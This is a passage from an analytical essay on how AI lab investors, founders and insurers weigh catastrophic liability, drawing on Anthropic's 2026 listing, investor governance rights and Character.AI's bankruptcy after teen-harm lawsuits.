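These figures also leave out investors' dislike of risk they can't diversify away. Spreading money across companies protects an investor if one of them fails, but not against a shock that hits them all, which economists call systematic risk. In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) argues that index funds should use their influence to reduce such risks, mainly climate change, financial crises and social instability, even if that somewhat lowers expected returns. If investors counted a dollar lost in a market-wide crash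 as $1.50, the universal owner in the third row would pay up to $9.75 billion a year.

Armour and Gordon are more hesitant about companies that are not banks. Tort law can make an industrial company compensate the people it directly injures, and a government that would rescue a failing bank may threaten an industrial company instead. BP recorded $42.7 billion in costs from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, after American officials hinted that it might lose its drilling licenses.

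A lab's liability for an AI accident would depend on the kind of harm. A lab that helped cause a pandemic would owe damages for direct injuries, at least up to the value of its assets. A model that disabled payment systems would cause mostly financial losses, for which courts generally award nothing. Armour and Gordon describe a software fault at Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 that stopped payments on more than 17 million accounts for three days. If a far larger failure cost other listed companies $5 trillion but left the lab unharmed, someone who owned only the lab would have no financial reason to prevent it, while a universal owner would still pay up to $5 billion a year to do so.

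### What a universal owner does not lose

Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, expects universal owners to resist companies that harm the rest of the market, but notes that hedge funds and other undiversified investors will view those companies differently. Most of this debate has been about climate change, where fossil fuel producers damage other companies in the same portfolio. The most detailed criticism of the universal-owner argument is in Tallarita (2023), *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, and much of it also applies to AI.

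An index fund owns shares in large companies, so it loses money from deaths or the destruction of homes and family businesses only if listed companies also lose workers, customers or property. If $9 trillion of the harm came from deaths, injuries and damage to small businesses, as in the fourth row of the table, the universal owner would reject the $5 billion precaution.

The fund's managers would also prefer measures that protect large companies, even when other measures would help more people. Tallarita gives the example of a company that moves its offices away from a rising sea, which does nothing for the neighbors who stay. With AI, a universal owner might get more for its money from better cybersecurity at big banks than from a safer model that also protected small hospitals.

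Index funds also own relatively little of the business done in poorer countries. Tallarita examined BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and mostly track an index. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America had 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but provided only 8% of the revenue of the companies in these funds. An engineered disease that spread mainly in those regions could kill millions of people and do little damage to the funds.

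Investors give even less weight to future people. Stock market investors discount future profits by about 7% a year, while most experts think society should discount climate damage by 1% to 3%. Tallarita calculates that a fund owning 1% of the economy would pay at most $55 million in 2023 to prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. At a 2% rate, it would pay about $2.2 billion. This objection is weaker for an AI accident that could happen next year, since most of the damage to companies would come at once. It still applies to anyone harmed much later, because at 7% a dollar of harm a century from now counts as about a tenth of a cent.

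Extinction would wipe out everything a universal owner has. If all other listed companies were worth $100 trillion, removing a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would be worth about $101 billion a year to an owner with equal fractions of everything, compared with $1.5 billion to someone who owned only the lab. But if each life is valued at $1 million, the expected deaths alone would cost $8 trillion a year. The $101 billion is a little over 1% of that, so even a universal owner's financial interest would be a very poor guide to how much care to take. Gordon warns that the people behind a fund may have interests apart from their portfolios, presumably including their own survival.

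Fund managers can also face conflicts between their own funds, which have different holdings. Tallarita imagines a cut in emissions that costs oil companies $1 trillion and gains other companies $1.2 trillion. State Street's S&P 500 fund would gain $2.6 billion, but its energy fund would lose $4.2 billion. A manager with both a broad fund and a technology fund could face the same conflict over AI. If the technology fund's other companies accounted for only $1 trillion of the $5 trillion market loss, the technology fund would pay no more than $2.5 billion a year for the precaution that the broad fund supports.

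Lawyers disagree about what managers may do in such cases. Kahan and Rock (2023) argue that sacrificing one company for the rest of the portfolio conflicts with corporate law and with managers' duties to clients who hold other portfolios. Gordon (2023) asks in reply why directors may run a company to suit its controlling shareholders but not its diversified ones. *Rewiring Corporate Law in an Interconnected World* (Enriques and Romano 2022) proposes encouraging portfolio-minded shareholders only at companies central enough to cause a catastrophe. Other companies would keep maximizing their own value. A lab that could cause $10 trillion of harm seems to belong in the first group.

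### The gains from faster AI

A universal owner also owns the companies that would profit from better AI, and those profits can change whether it supports a risky release. In the earlier example, an early release adds $50 billion to the lab's value but brings a 1% chance of the $10 trillion accident. Someone who owned only the lab would welcome the release, since the expected loss is just $15 billion. An owner with the same fraction of everything also has to count a 1% chance of losing $5 trillion elsewhere, which raises the expected loss to $65 billion. That owner would oppose the release unless it added more than $15 billion to the value of the other companies.

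But the new model might also make other companies more productive. The universal owner will switch from opposing the release to supporting it if it adds a little more than $15 billion to their combined value. If those companies are worth $100 trillion in total, this is a rise of only 0.015%, far less than the market often moves in a day. No one could measure an effect that small in advance, so an owner who was already optimistic about AI could easily justify the release.

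Some of these gains are good for society too, and an investor who owned only the lab would have ignored them. But universal owners gain from higher profits whether or not anyone else benefits. If a company replaces its staff with AI and saves $1 billion in wages, the universal owner records a gain of $1 billion, even though much of that money has moved from workers to shareholders. On the other hand, cheaper services or better medicines may bring customers large benefits that shareholders don't capture. It is therefore hard to say whether universal owners want AI to move faster or slower than the public should want.

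Whether a universal owner supports a precaution also depends on how much delay it causes. Testing that costs the lab $5 billion but delays nothing doesn't reduce the gains in the rest of the portfolio. A six-month pause could cost other companies far more than it costs the lab, so a universal owner might support the testing but reject the pause. If customers moved to another listed lab during the pause, though, the universal owner would recover much of the lost profit through its shares in that lab.

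### Amazon and Google as shareholders

Hyperscalers have large stakes in the labs and large businesses of their own that depend on AI, so they would tend to lose money on both at once. A shareholder that owned 14.5% of the $1.5 trillion lab, the same share Amazon has in Anthropic, would support the $5 billion precaution if it expected the accident to cost its own business more than about $510 billion. With a 13.3% stake, the share Google has in Anthropic, the threshold would be about $470 billion.

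Losses of that size are plausible for companies worth trillions of dollars. After a catastrophe, governments might restrict every lab's most capable models, leaving Amazon and Google with idle data centers as well as worthless shares. Google could also lose much of the business it has built on its own Gemini models. A smaller accident that ruined only one lab would cost them much less, so the value they placed on the precaution would be closer to an ordinary shareholder's.

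These investors are also suppliers, so part of a lab's safety budget may come back to them. Through its stake, Amazon would bear about $725 million of the $5 billion bill. If the lab spent $3 billion of that money on computing from Amazon, at a 25% profit margin, Amazon would get back $750 million, slightly more than its share of the bill. But if the lab trained fewer models for safety reasons and rented $10 billion less computing from Amazon each year, Amazon would lose $2.5 billion in annual profit at the same margin. Amazon therefore has more reason to favor safety work that uses a lot of computing than a decision not to train a dangerous model.

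Google has another interest because it competes with Anthropic, which it partly owns. If a precaution at Anthropic sent customers to Gemini, Google would bear about 13% of Anthropic's lost profit and keep all of its own additional profit. That incentive could lead Google to support considerable caution at Anthropic, but would give it no reason to slow its own models.

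## Do investors have enough influence for their tolerance of risk to matter?

An investor's tolerance for risk affects a lab only if the investor can act on it, by refusing to invest, paying less for shares, choosing directors, voting, setting terms in a computing contract or selling. Google, for example, would profit if Anthropic were more cautious, but its Anthropic shares have no voting rights. At the largest American labs, founders or a nonprofit hold most of the formal power.

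### Who controls the labs

Anthropic has seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of them. Shareholders elect the other three, but the founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. The trustees choose their own successors, as Zinner explains, so investors have no say in who becomes a trustee either.

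This arrangement could change. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the ordinary Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust, according to Mowshowitz.

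Electing directors also gives only indirect influence over whether a model is released. The Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. Their decision needs approval from both the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses unavoidable risks, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

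Outside shareholders who thought the Trust was failing at its job could sue to enforce its agreement only if they had held 10% of certain voting shares for at least a year. That is around 900 million shares, worth about $75 billion, by a rough count from the November figures.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI's business but appoints and removes all of its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."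 The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board.

Founders control the other big developers through their votes. They have 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 60.8% at Meta, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). They own less than 20% of either company's economic value, but some of their shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk has also long held a majority of SpaceX's votes.

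### Refusing to invest, or paying less

Investors have the most power over a lab that is about to run out of money. They can also shape an industry without voting, by choosing which founders to fund. If venture funds back only founders with bold plans, cautious founders never get to run a frontier lab.

Anthropic no longer depends on investors from month to month. It has nearly $250 billion in cash, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Sharma suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. If a delay cut Anthropic's revenue by a third for 90 days, the company would lose about $5.5 billion, or roughly 2% of its cash, so investors could not force an early release by threatening to withhold new money.

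A delay of a year or two would be harder. Anthropic has promised to spend more than three times its cash on computing, and the rest must come from customers, lenders or new investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions. Investors therefore have more influence over a long pause, or over how much computing a lab buys, than over a few extra weeks of testing.

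Investors can also make capital more expensive. Suppose Anthropic promised to spend an extra $5 billion a year on safety forever, and investors saw no benefit in it. At a 7% discount rate, the promise would cost shareholders about $71 billion in present value, or nearly $4 a share on the fully diluted count. If buyers had paid that much less per share in November, Anthropic would have raised about $5.6 billion less (out of roughly $117 billion). The company could easily have afforded this, though each founder would have been nearly $1 billion poorer on paper.

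Investors do consider who controls a company. Before the listing, the research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0, but thought this could fall to 5.5 depending on what the prospectus revealed about founder control and the Trust. Anthropic had warned Class A shareholders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter," but buyers still paid more than its expected price range.

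Figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, suggest that shares with weak voting rights have been good investments. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may have paid less for the shares because of the weaker voting rights, which would have raised their later returns, or the most promising founders may have been able to insist on keeping control. In either case, investors have been willing to buy shares with weak voting rights.

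Selling shares is a weaker form of pressure, because the buyer may care even less about safety than the seller. A sale affects a lab mainly if it lowers the share price, which makes it more expensive to raise capital and pay employees in stock. Amazon or Google could sell enough to lower Anthropic's share price, but this would also reduce the value of their remaining shares. Their nonvoting stock also converts to Class A stock when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, so the buyer would get voting rights that Amazon and Google did not have.

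### Terms in computing contracts

Suppliers that own shares in an AI company also have contractual rights that the shares don't give them. Zinner explains that Anthropic's contracts govern when it can draw financing, which delivery milestones release payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and owns some Anthropic stock. A supplier in that position could ask for safety tests before providing more computing, but it could also press for faster growth to make sure it got paid.

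The publicly known terms favor growth. AMD, for instance, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. AMD paid half of this at the listing, but the other half depends on further milestones, so Anthropic would get that money later if it postponed a data center for safety reasons. Zinner notes that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. But fixed commitments make a pause more expensive even if no supplier applies pressure, because the developer must keep paying for computing while it holds back a finished model.

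### How shareholders have voted on AI

Shareholders of listed American companies can put proposals on the ballot at annual meetings, usually as requests that the board can ignore. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, finds that support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Across American companies, Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, counts 13 AI proposals on ballots in the first half of 2026, with average support of 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. Support for shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 24% in 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026).

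The table shows support for some of the more popular AI proposals. The Microsoft figure comes from the proposal's supporters, in Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

| Request to the company | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on how AI and data centers affect its climate targets | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
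| Report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| Report on whether it can detect customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services | Microsoft | Over 26% | Vote due December 8 |

Founders' votes make support among outside shareholders look smaller than it is. TechGraph reports that the 2025 proposal on data at Alphabet got 1.54 billion votes for and 10.9 billion against. The 2026 version got 12.3%, which is about 26% of the outside votes if the founders opposed it and everyone voted. The same calculation gives 26% at Meta. Proposals to give every share one vote won about two-thirds of the outside votes at both companies, but the founders' votes were enough to defeat them.

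Even so, most outside shareholders opposed the AI proposals. A request that Alphabet formally put its audit committee in charge of AI oversight got even less support, at 3.7% in 2026. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Mishra suggests that companies now disclose more and that some investors fear a political backlash.

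These votes are weak evidence of how investors view a catastrophe, because the proposals mostly concerned climate targets, privacy, misinformation and jobs. A shareholder could reject all of them and still want a lab to spend billions preventing a pandemic.

Shareholders may soon find it harder to put proposals to a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, stopped reviewing most companies' decisions to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026, and none of them reached a vote. The commission has also proposed rescinding the rule that gives shareholders access to the ballot (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' access through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

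### Microsoft's call for caution in 2026

Microsoft, a large investor, responded publicly to a safety incident in September 2026. Its AI chief cited a security breach as evidence that the industry had lost control of its technology and asked rivals to coordinate, according to Duprey's *Microsoft AI CEO Agrees* (2026). Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026) describes the appeal as part of a 15,000-word manifesto.

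Microsoft also develops its own models and would benefit if its rivals slowed down. Two months later, it bought stock in Anthropic's November share sale. It may have considered Anthropic one of the more careful labs, but its worries about the industry did not stop it from investing more.

### OpenAI in November 2023

The best-known case of investors influencing a lab depended little on votes. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on it. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and the colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned four days after his firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

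Stokel-Walker attributes the reversal to the employees' revolt and pressure from investors. The two are hard to separate because Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat believable. Many employees also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

An independent review later found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so this was not a case of investors overturning a safety decision. But it does show that directors with full legal authority may be unable to use it if the staff can leave for a rich company that already has the computing power they need. A board that tried to stop a valuable release could face the same threat.

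### What founders and employees have to lose

Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so each would lose a great deal if the company collapsed. But each has pledged to give away 80% of this stock. Losing money meant for charity would not change how a founder lives, so the pledge may make the founders somewhat more willing to take risks, unless they care about the causes as much as about their own fortune.

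Employees' financial interests depend on when they joined. An early employee with $5 million in shares and few other savings would be badly hurt if the share price collapsed. A new employee with options to buy stock at $83 gains if the price rises above that, but the options pay nothing whether it falls to $60 or to zero. The new employee therefore has a financial reason to favor a risky release, though losing a good job would also hurt.

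Founder control can make a lab more or less careful than its outside shareholders would like. In the earlier example of the $5 billion precaution, a founder who feared ruin might pay up to $3 billion a year, which is more than a diversified investor who ignored the rest of the portfolio would pay but less than a universal owner would. If the founder decides on financial grounds, the lab rejects a precaution that the universal owner wants.

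Founders also have motives other than money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission and the people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. This gives them legal room to choose safety over profit, but experts say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*).

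### Does founder control make investors' exposure irrelevant?

Investors' tolerance of risk has almost no effect on a well-funded lab's decision about a single release. Anthropic's outside shareholders, for example, cannot choose its directors or quickly cut off its funding, and they have no formal part in the decision. Even if they were no longer diversified and became terrified of a collapse, the chief executive could still release the same model on the same day.

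But founders are also shareholders, so limited liability protects them. Founder control therefore reduces much of the worry about diversified investors but hardly any of the worry about limited liability. Proposals to hold the people who control a company liable are also more relevant when a founder has control than when there is no dominant owner.

The opposing view is that nobody provides capital on this scale without conditions, and it is more convincing for a lab that has to keep raising money. Such a lab must offer a plan that investors like, and its founders may give up some caution long before anyone threatens them. Even then, investors are more likely to influence how fast a lab grows than which tests it runs. They can easily see revenue and data centers, but few of them could judge whether a safety test was good enough.

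## What can be seen of how AI investors treat catastrophic liability?

Investors rarely explain how much weight they give to a possible disaster, so most of the evidence is indirect. Anthropic warned buyers in writing about catastrophic risks before its November 2026 share sale, and they bought the shares anyway. A month earlier, the chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy after families sued it over harm to their children. Share prices and interest rates might also reflect investors' expectations of a catastrophe, though probably only faintly.

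### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the passage that drew the most attention, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company warned that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and added that people inside the company shared this concern. It also told investors that its best models could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and that people had already got around some of its safeguards.

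These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company leaves out of its prospectus, so companies have reason to include even unlikely risks. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played down the danger. He said it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary problems. Anthropic also had a reason to say less, since it warned that its public statements about AI risks could be used against it in court.

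In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes Anthropic for covering AI's risks to its shareholders but not to everyone else. A company writes a prospectus to tell buyers what they could lose, which does not include damages the company fails to pay. Anthropic could therefore describe shareholders' risks accurately while leaving out most of the cost of a $10 trillion accident.

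### Why the warnings did not put buyers off

The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic enlarged its initial public offering and sold the shares above its expected price range. The shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

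Perhaps buyers did not believe the warnings, though buyers who did might have paid almost as much. In the earlier example, a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion accident costs the shareholders of the $1.5 trillion lab an expected $1.5 billion a year. At a 7% discount rate, those expected losses are worth about $21 billion today, or $1.18 a share on Anthropic's diluted share count. A buyer who priced in the risk would pay $83 for a share that would otherwise be worth a little over $84.

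If shareholders also had to pay the $8.5 trillion in excess damages, and courts could collect it, their expected losses would rise by $8.5 billion a year. This would lower the share price by about another $6.70. That is a significant loss, but Anthropic's shares fell by more than twice as much between the opening and the close of their first day.

A buyer who was much more worried might still want the shares. A buyer who accepted Dario Amodei's lower estimate, a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, would value the shares roughly 10% lower, and the discount would be smaller if the disaster was likely to be decades away. Refusing to buy would not make the buyer safer, because somebody else would buy the shares and the lab would carry on. Some people might buy AI shares as protection against losing their jobs to AI, since the shares would probably rise if that happened.

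Strong demand therefore does not show whether buyers dismissed the risk or allowed for it in the price. Either way, the price would leave out damages that shareholders would never owe. The cleanest way to measure how much limited liability added to demand would be to sell shares in the same lab under two different liability rules, which nobody has done.

Other news also affected the price. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that people had once expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion. Investors were already worried about the debt behind new data centers, and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before the listing. Either could explain the lower valuation, even if investors had not thought about catastrophic risk.

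### Gaps in the labs' insurance

Many insurers seem reluctant to cover large AI losses. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover a catastrophic AI accident, Nolan reports. Anthropic's existing policies might not be enough either, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

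The gap already affects much smaller claims. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was 0.015% of the cost of a $10 trillion accident. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. If an accident triggered these promises, their holders could compete with injured strangers for whatever money Anthropic had left.

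An insurer might refuse to cover AI risks even if it thinks a disaster is very unlikely. Insurers have few past AI accidents from which to calculate a premium, and a fault in one widely used model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once, which an insurer might not survive paying.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had considered setting investors' money aside to pay future claims. The paper also reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was much lower. Setting money aside could help victims if it stopped the company from spending the money first and kept other creditors from claiming it. It would not by itself increase shareholders' liability, since a court could already take the company's cash. A fund of a few billion dollars would greatly help people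 with ordinary injuries but would cover almost none of the losses from a $10 trillion accident.

### Character.AI and the families who sued it

Character.AI let people talk to chatbots modeled on celebrities and fictional characters, or create their own. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. In March 2023, investors led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz put in $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion. It had no revenue at the time, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). In August 2024, Google hired both founders back and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, Fortune (2026) reports.

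Two months later, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google and both founders in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with the company's chatbots. Other families then sued, alleging that chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves or others, or had shown them sexual content. Character.AI later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

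In January 2026, newly unsealed court filings showed that the companies had agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's. The families lived in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the terms are confidential, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12.

### Did the lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed the company's bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In its court filings, the company emphasized costs more. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company blamed legal costs for part of its trouble but considered the business unsustainable even without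 them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* also reports that the company blamed high development costs.

The table's figures come from Adams's court declaration, as reported by Koebler and repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The 2026 costs are monthly averages for January through August.

| Item | Amount per month |
| --- | --- |
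| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Computing and staff cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even if revenue had stayed at its peak, the company would have lost $4.2 million a month before legal costs. In 2024, most of which passed before Garcia sued, computing alone cost more than twice the company's best monthly revenue.

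These figures also put a rough limit on the legal costs. If the company was losing $9 million a month with revenue at its peak, it was spending $14.3 million a month, of which $4.8 million went on everything except computing and staff. Legal costs would then have been at most about a third of spending, and probably much less, because the company had other bills. This estimate combines August's loss with average costs over eight months, so it is only approximate.

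Lawsuits can harm a company beyond its legal bills, however. Restricting teenagers' use probably cost Character.AI some revenue. The company also needed new investors to cover its losses, and investors are reluctant to fund a startup that may have to pay their money to plaintiffs.

Character.AI would probably have struggled even without the lawsuits, so its bankruptcy is weak evidence that injury claims ruin AI startups. It is better evidence of what happens to injured people when a startup runs out of money for other reasons.

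### Who could still be paid

Disney offered $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive license to Character.AI's intellectual property. A second bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI picked Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder one day after the bidder was incorporated, and asked the court to keep the identity of the bidder's financial backer confidential. Character.AI scheduled an auction for December 1 and a court hearing for December 3 and 4.

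Character.AI sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Under such a sale, a family with a claim against Character.AI could pursue the buyer only if the buyer had agreed to take on that claim. Otherwise, the family would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, the company's other assets, any insurance, and other defendants.

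Character.ai valued its assets at $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and had more than $50 million in debt. But its software and user accounts are worth only what someone will pay. If the two bids brought in $30 million, and the company had nothing else worth selling and owed $50 million, its creditors would get 60 cents on the dollar. If families with unsettled cases then proved another $100 million in claims, all the creditors, including those families, would get 20 cents on the dollar.

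The payments could be lower still, because secured lenders, bankruptcy lawyers and the costs of keeping the platform running are usually paid first. If Character.AI went on losing $8 million a month, two months of losses would use up more than half of the $30 million. Families who had settled would be much better off if they had received their money before the filing, because otherwise they would generally have to wait with the other unsecured creditors.

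The sale could also bring the interests of injured families into conflict with those of other families. Character.AI proposed to sell private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations. Excluding those conversations would protect the children's privacy, but it could lower the sale price and leave less money for people the chatbots had injured.

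### What happened to the investors and Google

The Information reported in August 2024 that Character.AI would use Google's license fee to buy out its 2023 investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times the valuation at which they had invested. They seem to have made a profit on a company that may be unable to pay the people it injured, and most of the lawsuits came after they had sold.

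A bankruptcy court can sometimes take back payments that left a company unable to pay its debts. Federal law generally reaches back two years, and the Google deal was two years and two months old when Character.AI filed, but state laws often allow four. However, Google's fee paid for the buyout, so it might be hard to prove that the buyout left the company worse off than before the deal.

Google could afford to pay any likely award in these cases. It owned part of Character.AI, but that would not have made it liable, so the families' lawyers argued that Google was responsible for the technology behind the chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed Garcia's case against Google to continue. Google settled before trial, so no court decided whether it was liable. The terms are confidential, so the public doesn't know how much of the money came from Google. In the bankruptcy, Google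 would be paid for its shares only after every creditor had been paid, but it would rank equally with the families for any ordinary bill Character.AI owed it.

Google and Disney made similar arrangements with Character.AI, though Google's deal was worth 90 times the two bankruptcy bids combined. Each hired some of the company's staff and sought a license to its technology, but left behind the company and the claims against it. Disney hired Character.AI's previous chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its chief technology officer in September, a month before the bankruptcy. Such deals let a rich company get much of what it wants from a startup without automatically taking on its debts to injured people, though there are other good reasons for them, such as avoiding a long merger review.

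Anthropic could easily pay damages on this scale, but Character.AI, once valued at $1 billion, may not be able to. For small AI companies, limited liability can matter even when the victims are a few families.

### How share prices react to accidents and new laws

Economists often measure investors' reactions with an event study, which compares how a share moves after unexpected news with how it would be expected to move given the rest of the market. Such studies are difficult to do for the leading labs. OpenAI has no listed shares, so an accident there would show up mainly in the shares of its investors. If the accident took $100 billion off OpenAI's value, Microsoft's stake of about 27% would lose about $27 billion. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is less than 0.7%, which is an ordinary movement for a single day.

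Anthropic's own shares should react more clearly, but they have traded only since November 19. If a new liability law led shareholders to expect an extra loss of $1 billion a year, the price would fall by about 79 cents a share at a 7% discount rate. The shares fell by more than ten times that amount on their second day of trading.

Even a large fall in a company's share price would be hard to interpret. After an accident, investors might be expecting damages, lost customers or new government restrictions. A liability law could lower the share price by making safety more expensive, or raise it if smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against California's proposed AI safety law in 2024, which shows that some investors care about such laws, but not whether they were worried about catastrophic damages, everyday lawsuits or slower growth.

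Because of limited liability, share prices don't reflect some bad news. If a lab worth $1.5 trillion caused a disaster and a court then raised the expected damages from $2 trillion to $10 trillion, the victims' unpaid claim would grow much larger. The share price would hardly move, because the shares would already be worth little or nothing.

### Prices when nobody can collect

The risk of human extinction is even harder to find in share prices. An investor who expects a company to fail can profit by betting against its shares, but nobody would survive extinction to pay or collect on such a bet. Extinction would also make every company's shares worthless, so fear of it need not lower an AI lab's share price relative to a supermarket's.

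Interest rates might be more informative. Suppose a lender wants an average return of 2% on a one-year loan, but there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to repay it. The lender needs to charge about 3%, because 0.99 × 1.03 ≈ 1.02. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish reason similarly in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023). They argue that long-term interest rates, after inflation, should rise if people expect AI either to destroy humanity or to make everyone much richer, because in both cases people have less reason to save.

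Small risks of extinction have little effect on interest rates. A 0.1% annual chance would raise the rate in this example from 2% to about 2.1%. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years would add about half a percentage point. Government borrowing or heavy spending on data centers could easily raise rates by as much. Rates could also rise because people expect AI to go very well.

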